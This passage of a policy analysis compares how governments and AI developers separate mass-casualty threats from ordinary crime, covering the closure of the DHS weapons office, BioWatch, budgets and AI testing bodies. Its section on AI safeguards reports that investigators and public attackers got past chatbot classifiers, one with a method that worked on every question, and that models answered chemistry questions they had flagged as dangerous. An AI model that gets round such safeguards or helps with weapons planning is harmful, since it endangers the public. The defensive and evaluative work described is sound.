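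The objection to narrow limits is that dangerous conduct can fall outside a statute's categories. Harris could possess plague because the law required proof of a purpose, and someone in Britain planning an attack alone could escape prosecution because he was not acting for a cause. Small crimes may also be rehearsals for larger attacks. In December 1994, Aum Shinrikyo murdered a man in Osaka with the nerve agent VX, three months before it attacked the Tokyo underground. A chemical weapons law that applied only to attacks on crowds would not have covered that killing.

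Both sides are partly right, and Hall's approach meets most of their concerns by treating offences and powers separately. An offence can cover every motive, because the prosecution must prove the intention in open court. Secret or unusually coercive powers need a narrower scope, because officials use them on suspicion alone and the person affected may never find out. The separation is imperfect, since any serious new offence also gives police grounds to arrest people and search their homes, but the courts have long experience of controlling these ordinary powers.

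Specialists can also use ordinary law for some of their work, so a unit that can call on fraud investigators needs fewer exceptional powers of its own. Hall describes how, from 2018 onward, police managed Ahmed Aweys, an Islamist extremist, with terrorism convictions, a fraud conviction, special restrictions and a court order designed for serious criminals.

### A drafting checklist

A legislator can test a draft power against six questions before voting on it. The numbers of victims, days and years below are illustrative.

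1. Trigger: what must officials show before they use it? For an offence of preparation, they should have to prove an intention to kill and a step towards doing it, whatever the motive. A secret search should require evidence of a planned attack that could kill, say, ten or more people. For a substance such as sarin, which has almost no innocent use, unauthorised possession should be enough.

2. Scope: which weapons and people does it cover? The draft should list the agents that always count and include other chemicals only when the conduct endangers many people. It should exempt medicine, research and work on defences. The drafters can then try it on real cases. Harris's plague and the VX in Osaka should fall inside, and Bond's powder and Kurtz's cultures outside.

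3. Authorising body: who outside the unit must agree? A judge should approve searches and surveillance, and a senior prosecutor should approve charges of preparation. In an emergency the unit could act first and apply to the judge within two days. If the judge refused, it would have to stop and destroy what it had collected.

4. Permitted secondary use: what may officials do with evidence of other crimes? The limit in the sharing agreement suits special powers too: officials may pass on what they find by chance, but may not go looking for it. In 2024 Congress adopted a rule of this kind for one large store of intercepted messages, when it barred the FBI, with some exceptions, from searching it solely for evidence of crime.

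5. Reporting: what will the public learn? The unit should publish the number of uses each year by type of offence, along with refusals, charges and convictions. Without the breakdown by offence, nobody could have seen how rarely secret searches concerned terrorism. In Britain the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) covers arrests, the use of special powers and their oversight. A reviewer with security clearance should examine the cases that have to stay secret.

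6. Expiry: when must the legislature vote again? Secret and coercive powers should lapse after five years unless it renews them. Section 213 had no expiry date, although several other parts of the Patriot Act did. Licensing and inspection need a softer arrangement, such as a compulsory review with the rules staying in force meanwhile. In July 2023 Congress let the law behind its anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants lapse, and inspectors lost their authority over some 3,200 sites that the government considered high-risk.

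## Paying for a track whose success is invisible

A legislature can renew a legal power every five years, but each year it has to pay the people who use it. A unit that works to prevent mass-casualty attacks has to ask for that money with little to show except the absence of attacks. In 2026 the United States closed an office of this kind without knowing how much it had improved safety.

### The rise and fall of a weapons office

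The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told Congress in 2015 that it wanted to merge its scattered programmes against CBRN weapons. In December 2017 it formed the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, mainly from a nuclear detection office and a health office, and Congress wrote the office into law a year later. By October 2023 the office had a budget of $400 million, 400 contractors and more than 230 employees, including nuclear physicists and veterinarians, according to Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office’s salvation*. It had 56,000 personal radiation detectors in the field, 16,000 of them with state and local agencies.

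The office's head was the Secretary's principal adviser on these weapons and was supposed to coordinate customs, the Coast Guard and emergency managers, but she could not give any of them orders. The U.S. Code's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* left other officials in full control of their own staff, money and equipment.

*Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Currie, 2021) summarised for Congress a decade of GAO audits, which found problems in most of what the office did. In 2018 several branches of DHS were still buying chemical detectors separately. In 2019 the office was planning to change Securing the Cities, which pays for radiation detectors in large cities, without having studied the threat or what the cities needed. The office had also inherited a centre that was supposed to spot outbreaks early by combining other agencies' data. It could not get the raw data, so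 it relied on news and public reports, and mostly told those agencies what they already knew.

The office was also buying new radiation monitors to scan cargo at ports, in large part to reduce nuisance alarms, which come from harmless natural radioactivity in consumer goods. The monitors were more than three years late, according to the GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022). In tests, they set off more nuisance alarms than the monitors they were meant to replace.

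About a year after the office was written into law, it came last in a ranking of the best places to work in the federal government. By 2023 it ranked 430th out of 432, and officials blamed the merger of offices with clashing cultures. The GAO made 18 recommendations between 2018 and March 2024, of which DHS had fully carried out nine, though five of the other nine were new.

The 2018 law authorized the office for only five years. As the deadline of 21 December 2023 approached, committees in both chambers had approved bills to save it, but the House had no Speaker and could not vote on them. DHS told its other branches to leave vacant any job that one of the office's employees could fill. Contractors began to leave for more secure work. The office lasted a little over two years past the deadline.

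The Trump administration proposed dismantling it, and Congress agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). DHS's annual spending law normally forbids the department to reorganise itself without explicit permission. Section 513 of the U.S. Senate's *Homeland Security and Further Additional Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), which became law on 30 April, gives that permission for this office. It lets DHS move the office's functions to other branches according to a table in an explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*. Grouped by recipient, the sums are:

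| Recipient | Funding for 2026 | Main functions received |
|---|---:|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | $216.7 million | Training and exercises, Securing the Cities, biological support |
| DHS headquarters | $57.2 million | Risk assessment, detection planning, the outbreak data centre |
| Science and Technology Directorate | $54.4 million | Research on detection and forensics |
| Customs and Border Protection | $42.1 million | Radiation monitors at ports and border crossings |
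| Coast Guard, airport security and Secret Service | $4.6 million | Portable detectors |
| Total (before rounding) | $374.9 million | |

Most of the money therefore survived, but the office and its assistant secretary position did not. Under the statement, the Secretary is to appoint a senior civil servant to coordinate the work, and is to brief Congress within 90 days on how DHS will avoid any "degradation" of it. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) has no heading for the office.

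### Callahan's defence and the case for dispersal

Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office from 2023 to 2025, had argued against closing it in *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill. She called it an insurance policy against attacks that could kill thousands and cost trillions, and said it cost less than 1 per cent of the department's budget. She wrote that no single state could afford to prepare for a radiological or biological attack. She also said the office had coordinated trained teams from as far away as Massachusetts and Florida to help protect the Indianapolis 500 motor race.

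Her most interesting example is Seattle, where local officials told her that the committees overseeing the office's air samplers were the only place where the city's public health and public safety leaders met regularly. She wrote that members of that group were the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States, although the samplers were not designed to find it. This is a good argument for paying someone to bring those people together, but FEMA could do that too.

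The case for dispersal is strongest for equipment. Customs officers run the port monitors and handle every nuisance alarm, so they have more reason than a separate office to insist on a machine that works. Chemical Facility Security News supports transferring the equipment to them and says training fits well at FEMA, which already runs much of the department's other training. But it predicts that the work will lose influence, because a civil service coordinator has less standing than an assistant secretary.

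That loss could matter more than the gains. In a bad hurricane season, FEMA's leaders will focus on hurricanes, and customs has migrants and drugs to deal with. The new coordinator will have to persuade both agencies to keep working on something that has not happened. The coordinator will also rank lower than Callahan did and have no more power to give orders than Callahan had.

### BioWatch

Those air samplers belong to BioWatch, an example of how a protected budget can keep a weak programme running. DHS launched it in 2003, after the anthrax letters, to detect five biological agents that an attacker might spray over a city. By 2021 it had about 600 collectors, mostly outdoors, in more than 30 areas.

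The system is slow because a person has to carry each sample to a laboratory. Suppose an attacker releases anthrax at eight on Monday morning, just after a technician has started a new sample. The collector may run until eight on Tuesday, the sample may take until noon to reach the laboratory, and the result may arrive at eight that evening, 36 hours after the release. Even a warning that late could save many lives, because antibiotics work best when people take them before falling ill.

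The bigger problem was that DHS did not know what the collectors could detect. By 2015, twelve years after the launch, it had not set technical performance requirements, such as the smallest release the system must detect. Without them, nobody could tell whether a negative result meant clean air or an attack too small or too far away for the collectors to detect. DHS had deployed BioWatch quickly and without enough testing, to meet what it saw as an urgent need.

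Attempts to replace it also went badly. In 2009 DHS approved an automatic detector without first establishing that it needed one or properly comparing the alternatives. It cancelled the purchase in 2014, when a new analysis found no overwhelming benefit to justify the cost. A later project combined sensors with anomaly-detection software, because pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce sensor readings similar to those from a biological agent. When Currie testified in 2021, nobody had used such software to detect biological attacks in a city.

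BioWatch never faced the attack it was built to detect, so no losses exposed its faults, and its managers could keep asking for money by citing the threat.

### Thirty people at the White House

The opposite mistake is to cut a useful team because nothing has happened lately. By the end of Joe Biden's term, about 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, coordinating the federal agencies that deal with biological hazards and advising senior officials on the science. After Donald Trump returned to office, his administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on the subject, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, a summary of an August 2026 Washington Post investigation.

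The administration also closed the White House office for pandemic preparedness, then reopened it in the spring of 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By August officials were rebuilding other parts of the preparedness work and had started a new initiative with the health department. The rebuilding was still incomplete in September, when the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore White House capacity.

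A small White House coordinating team is cheap but easy to remove, because a president can reassign its staff without asking Congress. Closing the DHS office, by contrast, took an act of Congress. New recruits need time to learn whom to call at each agency, and an outbreak is a bad time to start learning.

### What $400 million has to achieve

Break-even analysis is a way to judge such budgets without knowing how much good they do. It calculates how much a programme would have to reduce the annual probability of an attack to be worth its cost, by dividing the programme's annual cost by the loss from one attack.

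The invented attack from the earlier comparison with fraud would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year. To break even, an office that costs $400 million a year must lower that chance by 0.04 percentage points ($400 million ÷ $1 trillion), from 0.5 to 0.46 per cent. This is a relative cut of 8 per cent, and would lengthen the average interval between attacks from 200 years to about 217. An office that prevented no attacks would be equally valuable if it reduced the harm from each one by 8 per cent, for instance by getting antibiotics to people sooner.

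The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, all of which are illustrative here:

| Loss from one attack | Average interval | Expected loss per year | Cut in risk that justifies $400 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 trillion | 50 years | $20 billion | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 200 years | $5 billion | 8% |
| $1 trillion | 2,000 years | $500 million | 80% |
| $100 billion | 200 years | $500 million | 80% |
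| $100 billion | 2,000 years | $50 million | Impossible |

In the second row, a supporter of the office has to believe it would stop about one attack in twelve, which many people would find plausible. If attacks are ten times rarer or ten times less costly, the office would have to stop about four out of five, which is hard to believe of any single agency. The probability of an attack should also be the one that remains after everyone else has done their work, because counting attacks the FBI would have stopped anyway makes the office seem more cost-effective than it is.

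The same method makes a small team look very cheap. If 30 White House staff cost $250,000 each a year, including overheads, the team costs $7.5 million a year. If a $1 trillion loss occurs on average once every 200 years, the team pays for itself by reducing the risk by 0.15 per cent.

The method is much less useful for deciding where to put the work. The choice in 2026 was between one office and several, and the dispersed functions received only about $25 million less than the office's budget in 2023. Even if dispersal saves $25 million a year, raising the annual chance of the attack from 0.5 per cent to anything above 0.5025 per cent would outweigh the saving. Neither Callahan nor her opponents could estimate the change in risk that precisely, so they had to argue about rank, expertise and who should buy the monitors.

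### What exercises, covert tests and audits can measure

Nobody can measure an 8 per cent cut in the risk directly. It would only raise the chance of 25 years without an attack from 88 to 89 per cent. A researcher counting attacks would need roughly half a million years of records with the office, and as many without it, to detect the difference at the usual standards of statistical confidence. The attackers, the weapons and the country would have to stay the same throughout.

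However, some of the steps a unit takes to reduce the risk can be measured. In another invented example, 20 per cent of attackers would have to bring radioactive material through a border crossing. New monitors and training raise the chance of catching them there from 30 to 70 per cent, and everyone caught is stopped. The programme then prevents 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, of attacks, which is exactly enough to justify $400 million in the main example. Inspectors can check both detection rates by sending people through with a harmless radioactive source. The 20 per cent is still a judgement, and it will shrink if attackers learn about the monitors and choose another route.

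Covert tests are the best check on detection, provided the officers on duty don't know about them, but it takes many tests to show that the miss rate is low. If officers catch all 20 test smugglers, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. After 60 tests without a miss, the upper limit is about 5 per cent. Testers should vary the route, the hiding place and the hour, since a crew that does well on a Tuesday morning may be less alert on a Sunday night. Investigators can test software in a similar way. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reports that safeguards on four leading chatbots failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans.

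Exercises are better for measuring coordination. An evaluator can time how long a police force takes to reach a weapons scientist at night, or how long a hospital takes to recognise nerve gas poisoning in an actor. Given the doubts about the nuclear search team's New Orleans exercise, an outsider should write the scenario and score the result. The most useful figure is often the number of faults from the last exercise that recurred.

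Audits can find problems unrelated to any attacker, such as late equipment, duplicated purchases and miserable staff. Much of the best evidence against the DHS office came from audits. But audits can also reward paperwork. DHS responded to the finding that its chemical defence was fragmented by producing a strategy in 2019 and an implementation plan in 2021. These may have helped, but neither shows that a Coast Guard crew would recognise a nerve agent any sooner.

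Counts of activity are the weakest measure. In October 2023 the office was sending staff to 22 events in a month and had 56,000 detectors, but neither figure shows whether anyone would have found a bomb. If budgets depended on such counts, staff would have a reason to hand out detectors and neglect harder work, as in the multitask model of the investigator.

Methods of measurement take years to develop, and a reorganisation can easily interrupt that work. In July 2025 the DHS office finished developing a procedure for finding gaps in the country's ability to detect threats, including radiological and nuclear ones, and planned to use it every year when setting its budget. Nine months later Congress approved the office's closure. The new coordinator should keep the procedure, because otherwise FEMA and customs will each look for gaps only in their own work.

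### Ring-fenced funds, shared services and all-hazards grants

A ring-fenced fund is money that managers may spend on only one purpose. It suits scarce specialists, because a manager who is short of money in a busy year can't move their salaries to fraud or border patrols. But it can also protect a failing programme. A legislature can reduce that danger by ring-fencing money for the purpose and requiring each programme to show that it works. It could have given BioWatch three years to show that it could detect a harmless test release of a stated size, and moved the money to faster hospital diagnosis or stocks of antibiotics if it failed.

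An expiry date for the whole fund is a clumsier remedy. It makes sense for a secret search power, because officials can start using it again after a lapse. But specialists whose office is about to expire look for other jobs, and the best ones will probably find them first. The DHS office's five-year limit put every job at risk in 2023, however well each programme was doing. A compulsory review a year or two before the money runs out would give legislators the same chance to close bad programmes without alarming staff in the others.

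Under a shared service, one unit buys equipment or employs experts for many agencies. The DHS office bought radiation detectors in bulk, which lowered the price for police forces and other agencies, and then trained officers to use them. The 2026 table gives customs, the Coast Guard, airport security and the Secret Service $1.29 million each for portable detection equipment. If the four agencies buy separately, they may lose some of the discount and end up with detectors that need different training.

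The port monitors show the main weakness of this model: the buyer does not have to use the equipment. The user should therefore help write the specification and be able to reject a machine that fails its tests. Central funds should pay for the experts and the basic training, while users pay for extra equipment, which gives the service a reason to satisfy them. If users had to pay for everything, a police chief with a tight budget would probably give up the radiation specialist before the patrol cars.

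All-hazards grants fund general preparedness in states and cities, which use much of what they buy in ordinary emergencies. A radio system bought for a chemical attack will show its faults in the next flood. But this flexibility is a problem for rare threats, because a mayor whose city has just flooded will reasonably spend the money on flood defences. A grant can reserve a small share, say a tenth, for things that floods never test, such as protective suits.

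Grants also leave local teams dependent on the agency that pays them. FEMA held back its preparedness grants for the 2025 fiscal year until the year's final week, and states still could not use the money nearly four months later, with the World Cup approaching. In response, Congress ordered FEMA to give states full access within ten business days of the 2026 act. It also required notice before FEMA pauses a grant, and set a cut of $100,000 to the agency's operating budget for each day it is late in opening applications. These rules may speed up payments, but a city should not rely on an annual grant to pay a specialist it cannot quickly replace.

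A sensible budget would use all three methods: ring-fenced money for specialists and a senior coordinator, a shared service for detectors and training, and all-hazards grants for most of the emergency response. It should also set aside a few per cent for covert tests and outside evaluators. The evaluators should report to the legislature or finance ministry that provides the money, because a unit that pays its own testers can choose easy tests.

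## What governments and AI developers have already separated

Governments and AI developers have already set up some separate arrangements for mass-casualty threats from AI, but most are small teams, tests and voluntary agreements. Few have the legal powers or dedicated funding of the older institutions that deal with weapons of mass destruction.

### Two British teams under one roof

Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body in the government's technology department, works on both everyday crime and mass-casualty threats. Ministers set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without an act of Parliament, so it needs developers' consent to test unreleased models. In February 2025 it took its present name and gained a criminal misuse team, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

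The two tracks have different partners. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a Commons committee that the institute's scientists assess models' dual-use scientific abilities with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The criminal misuse team works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Both groups can draw on colleagues who study how to measure any model's abilities accurately.

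The AI Security Institute is also more open about crime than about weapons. *Our Research Agenda* describes how its staff wrote requests for help with crime, reworded them many times and put them to a range of models. One request was for a way to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. Another AI model then graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The agenda acknowledges that the test used single text questions and measured only whether a model complied, not whether its answer would have helped a criminal. It gives no details of the institute's work on dual-use science.

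Keeping the most dangerous test questions secret is sensible, because a list of them would help an attacker. But it means outsiders have to take the tests for chemical and biological weapons on trust, although they can criticise the tests for embezzlement.

Hacking spans both tracks, and the institute covers it in a single programme with the National Cyber Security Centre that includes both attacks on national infrastructure and profitable cybercrime. By the time of the research agenda, the institute had built more than 80 automated tests. Its experts also probe models by hand, because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could achieve. A thief and a saboteur may exploit the same software flaw, so two separate teams would run many of the same tests.

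The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes research with national security and serious crime experts, including analysis of anonymised usage data and exercises in which specialists play criminals. The institute studies models and does not investigate suspects, so a company worried about a particular user would still have to call the police.

### The American testing centre

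The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump has ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", and *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) traces that order through NASA's offices.

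The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The department created it by administrative decision, and it gets access to models through agreements with their developers. Slides from NIST (2026) list tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities under national security, separately from tests of general skills such as mathematics. They mention no work on fraud. NIST's draft guidelines for developers follow the same division, with one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse.

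In one recent test, Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, worked with CAISSI on 600 chemistry questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. About 30 leading models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Their willingness to answer did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit in the way the researchers had expected.

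The questions are not public, so developers cannot train their models to pass. But Scale is not an ideal examiner, because Meta, which also develops AI models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025.

A benchmark also cannot show how much a model would help a novice. Researchers call this help "uplift", and they measure it by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet. If 10 of 50 people completed a harmless stand-in task with the internet and 15 of 50 completed it with the model, the model would appear to raise the success rate from 20 to 30 per cent, but chance could easily produce that gap. Researchers would need about 300 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, which is expensive when the task takes weeks in a laboratory.

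The public now learns less about the centre's findings. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. By November the "tiny" centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It still releases work on methods, though not results for particular models. Later that month it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) shows.

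The centre's independence is in doubt too. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said the White House arrangement was informal.

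One argument for the move is that findings are useless unless they reach decision-makers. But the White House also wants American companies to lead the world in AI, so a tester who works for it may hesitate to report that an American company's new model is dangerous. Without published results, outsiders would not notice this hesitation.

### An order about hacking

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains a version of both tracks. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026.

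Section 3 covers the most capable models. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

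Section 4 covers criminal enforcement and creates no new offence. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud when someone uses AI to break into a computer, or to commit another crime while breaking into one. Someone who uses a chatbot to write messages for a romance scam still commits wire fraud, but the section does not prioritize such cases.

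The separation is therefore in the rules and the data. Special procedures and secret tests apply to a few models, while prosecutors handle everyday crime under ordinary law. Little of this separation is secure. The order explicitly rules out reading Section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing, and a later president can revoke the order, as Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

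It also brought no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse it is supposed to run, which would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The report also warns that a voluntary scheme will miss models if major developers decline to take part. But the government can also use compulsion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and other developers will consider this when they decide whether to volunteer.

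Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). They had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

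Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend than keeping the rules secret, since a hacker would probably gain little from knowing how a hospital qualifies as a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. It also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better protected from pressure by AI companies than from pressure by the government.

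### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", in a social media post. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Because a president can set up such a group on his own authority, the next president can dissolve it just as easily.

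*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported the next day that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no visible part in the task force. CISA is the civilian agency that helps organisations such as power companies and hospitals defend their computers. It still had no visible part a month later. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators.

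Their worry is plausible. Under the June order, CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. An unusual attack would probably first appear at one of these organizations, as what looks like an ordinary computer fault, and they are used to calling CISA.

Clayton's workload is a further problem. He was also due to run the White House cyber office temporarily while the nominee for the post awaits Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Putting one person in charge of intelligence, AI coordination and cyber policy could help information move between the three areas, but he will have little time to follow any one case.

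### Biology classifiers and ordinary bans

AI developers separate the tracks inside their products. A company trains its chatbot to refuse both a request for a fake bank email and a request for ways to make a pathogen more dangerous. If the chatbot writes the email anyway, software may later notice a pattern of abuse and staff can close the account, though the customer may defraud a few people in the meantime. The company wants to block an answer about the pathogen before the customer can read it.

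Anthropic and OpenAI both decide when to add this extra protection by setting a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do. In 2025 Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain CBRN weapons. OpenAI's was similar, but its framework tracked only biological and chemical threats and left nuclear and radiological ones for further study, so the two companies' mass-casualty tracks covered slightly different threats.

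Anthropic and OpenAI have both turned on stricter protections without proof that a model had crossed the threshold for dangerous capability. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25 per cent, and those who also had the model, without its safeguards, scored 63 per cent, each with a margin of 13 points. A good plan is much easier to produce than a weapon, but Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out a dangerous level of help and turned on the stricter protections. OpenAI did the same that July for ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

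The main protection is a dedicated classifier. Anthropic's classifiers check the user's request and the model's reply, and can stop the reply partway through. OpenAI said that in ChatGPT agent, a fast program picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI could also ban the user or, under its separate rules on referrals, tell the police.

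Early tests suggested that such classifiers helped a lot but could still be evaded. In Anthropic's experiments, published in early 2025, they cut the success rate of a large set of attempts to evade the safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also refused about four more harmless requests in every thousand and raised the model's running costs by about 24 per cent. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. In 2026, federal investigators got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots, which is a further reason not to rely on such safeguards alone.

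A classifier of this kind would work badly against fraud. An email asking a customer to confirm a payment looks the same whether a bank or a thief sends it, so the classifier would have to block a lot of legitimate business. Dangerous biology is a narrower subject, although vaccine researchers work on some of the same questions.

Under vetted access, a company checks who researchers are and why they need the material, then relaxes the filter for their accounts. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards allowed for such exemptions, and OpenAI announced a special programme for life scientists alongside GPT-5. This resembles export licensing, because one customer can get information that another cannot. But a company's staff cannot get the intelligence that a licensing officer can request, and a researcher whom one company refuses can apply to another.

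The stricter regime also covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic added more than 100 security measures to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing them. Anyone who had the weights could run the model without a classifier. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this protection.

All these rules began as company policies, which companies can rewrite. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Since January 2026, California law has made these policies partly enforceable. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also sets a numerical threshold, which definitions of "mass-casualty" usually lack. It defines a catastrophe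 as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and it counts only certain causes, including expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU has the clearest legal separation. Under its AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

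The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

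That model would be above the threshold, while one with 100 billion parameters and the same training text would be below it, at 6 × 10²⁴. The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run rather than how dangerous the model is. The European Commission can also designate smaller models on other grounds, such as their abilities and number of users. A specialised program for designing proteins could fall outside the category, however dangerous, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

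In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how companies can comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. They must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model.

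Three of the four risks could involve mass casualties, but manipulation is broader and could include some large-scale deception that resembles ordinary fraud. The EU has therefore divided risks by scale rather than separating weapons from crime. National police remain responsible for fraud by individual users.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the act are mandatory. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the British or American testing bodies has a comparable power.

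### What is separate, and the gaps

| Arrangement | Legal basis | What is separate | What stays joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision; agreements with developers | People, partners and some data | Institute and testing methods |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Commerce Department decision; agreements with companies | National security tests | Agency; access to models |
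| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | President's authority; voluntary for developers | Rules and classified data for the best hacking models | Criminal law and existing budgets |
| Super Intelligence Force | President's announcement | Leadership, under the intelligence chief | Staff and powers of existing agencies |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Company policy, partly backed by California law | Thresholds, classifiers and vetted access | Model, company and account bans |
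| EU systemic-risk rules | AI Act, with a voluntary code | Duties for the largest models | AI Office, which also oversees other general-purpose models |

Nearly everything in the table concerns models. If a company finds a customer who seems to be planning a chemical attack, none of these bodies has the job of taking the case, checking it against police records and keeping it open. The serious-incident reports that the EU requires cover harm a model has already helped to cause. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life, but it is unclear how far that covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

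The United States has weaker arrangements for reviewing AI models' biological risks than their hacking risks. The June order established a threshold, a responsible official and a period of early access for models that are good at hacking, but nothing equivalent for models that could help someone make a pathogen. A small centre without a permanent leader is responsible for chemical and biological testing. A developer could complete the government's review of a model's hacking skills and release the model before anyone outside the company had examined its biological capabilities.

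Funding is the least visible part of these arrangements. Work under the June order competes for funding with the agencies' existing work. The companies pay for their own safeguards, and a classifier that adds to the cost of every conversation is tempting to cut when a rival charges less.

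## Choosing a design for AI

The five questions for deciding whether a threat needs its own track have different answers for different misuses of AI.

| Question | AI-assisted fraud | AI-assisted biological attack | AI-assisted hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a single failure be intolerable? | No | Yes | Only if it stops something like a hospital or a power grid |
| Are failures too rare to learn from? | No | Yes | Only the worst ones |
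| Would frequent cases crowd out the rare one? | No, fraud is the frequent case | Yes | Yes |
| Does the work need scarce or secret expertise? | No | Yes | Partly: many firms have the skills, but intelligence on foreign states is secret |
| Is there a chokepoint? | Bank payments, to some extent | Materials, equipment and DNA orders | None that every attacker must pass |

There is a strong case for a dedicated track for biological threats, almost no case for one for fraud, and hacking is in between. Several of the tools that institutions use to deal with weapons of mass destruction work much less well on AI, which limits how much a planner can usefully copy from those institutions.

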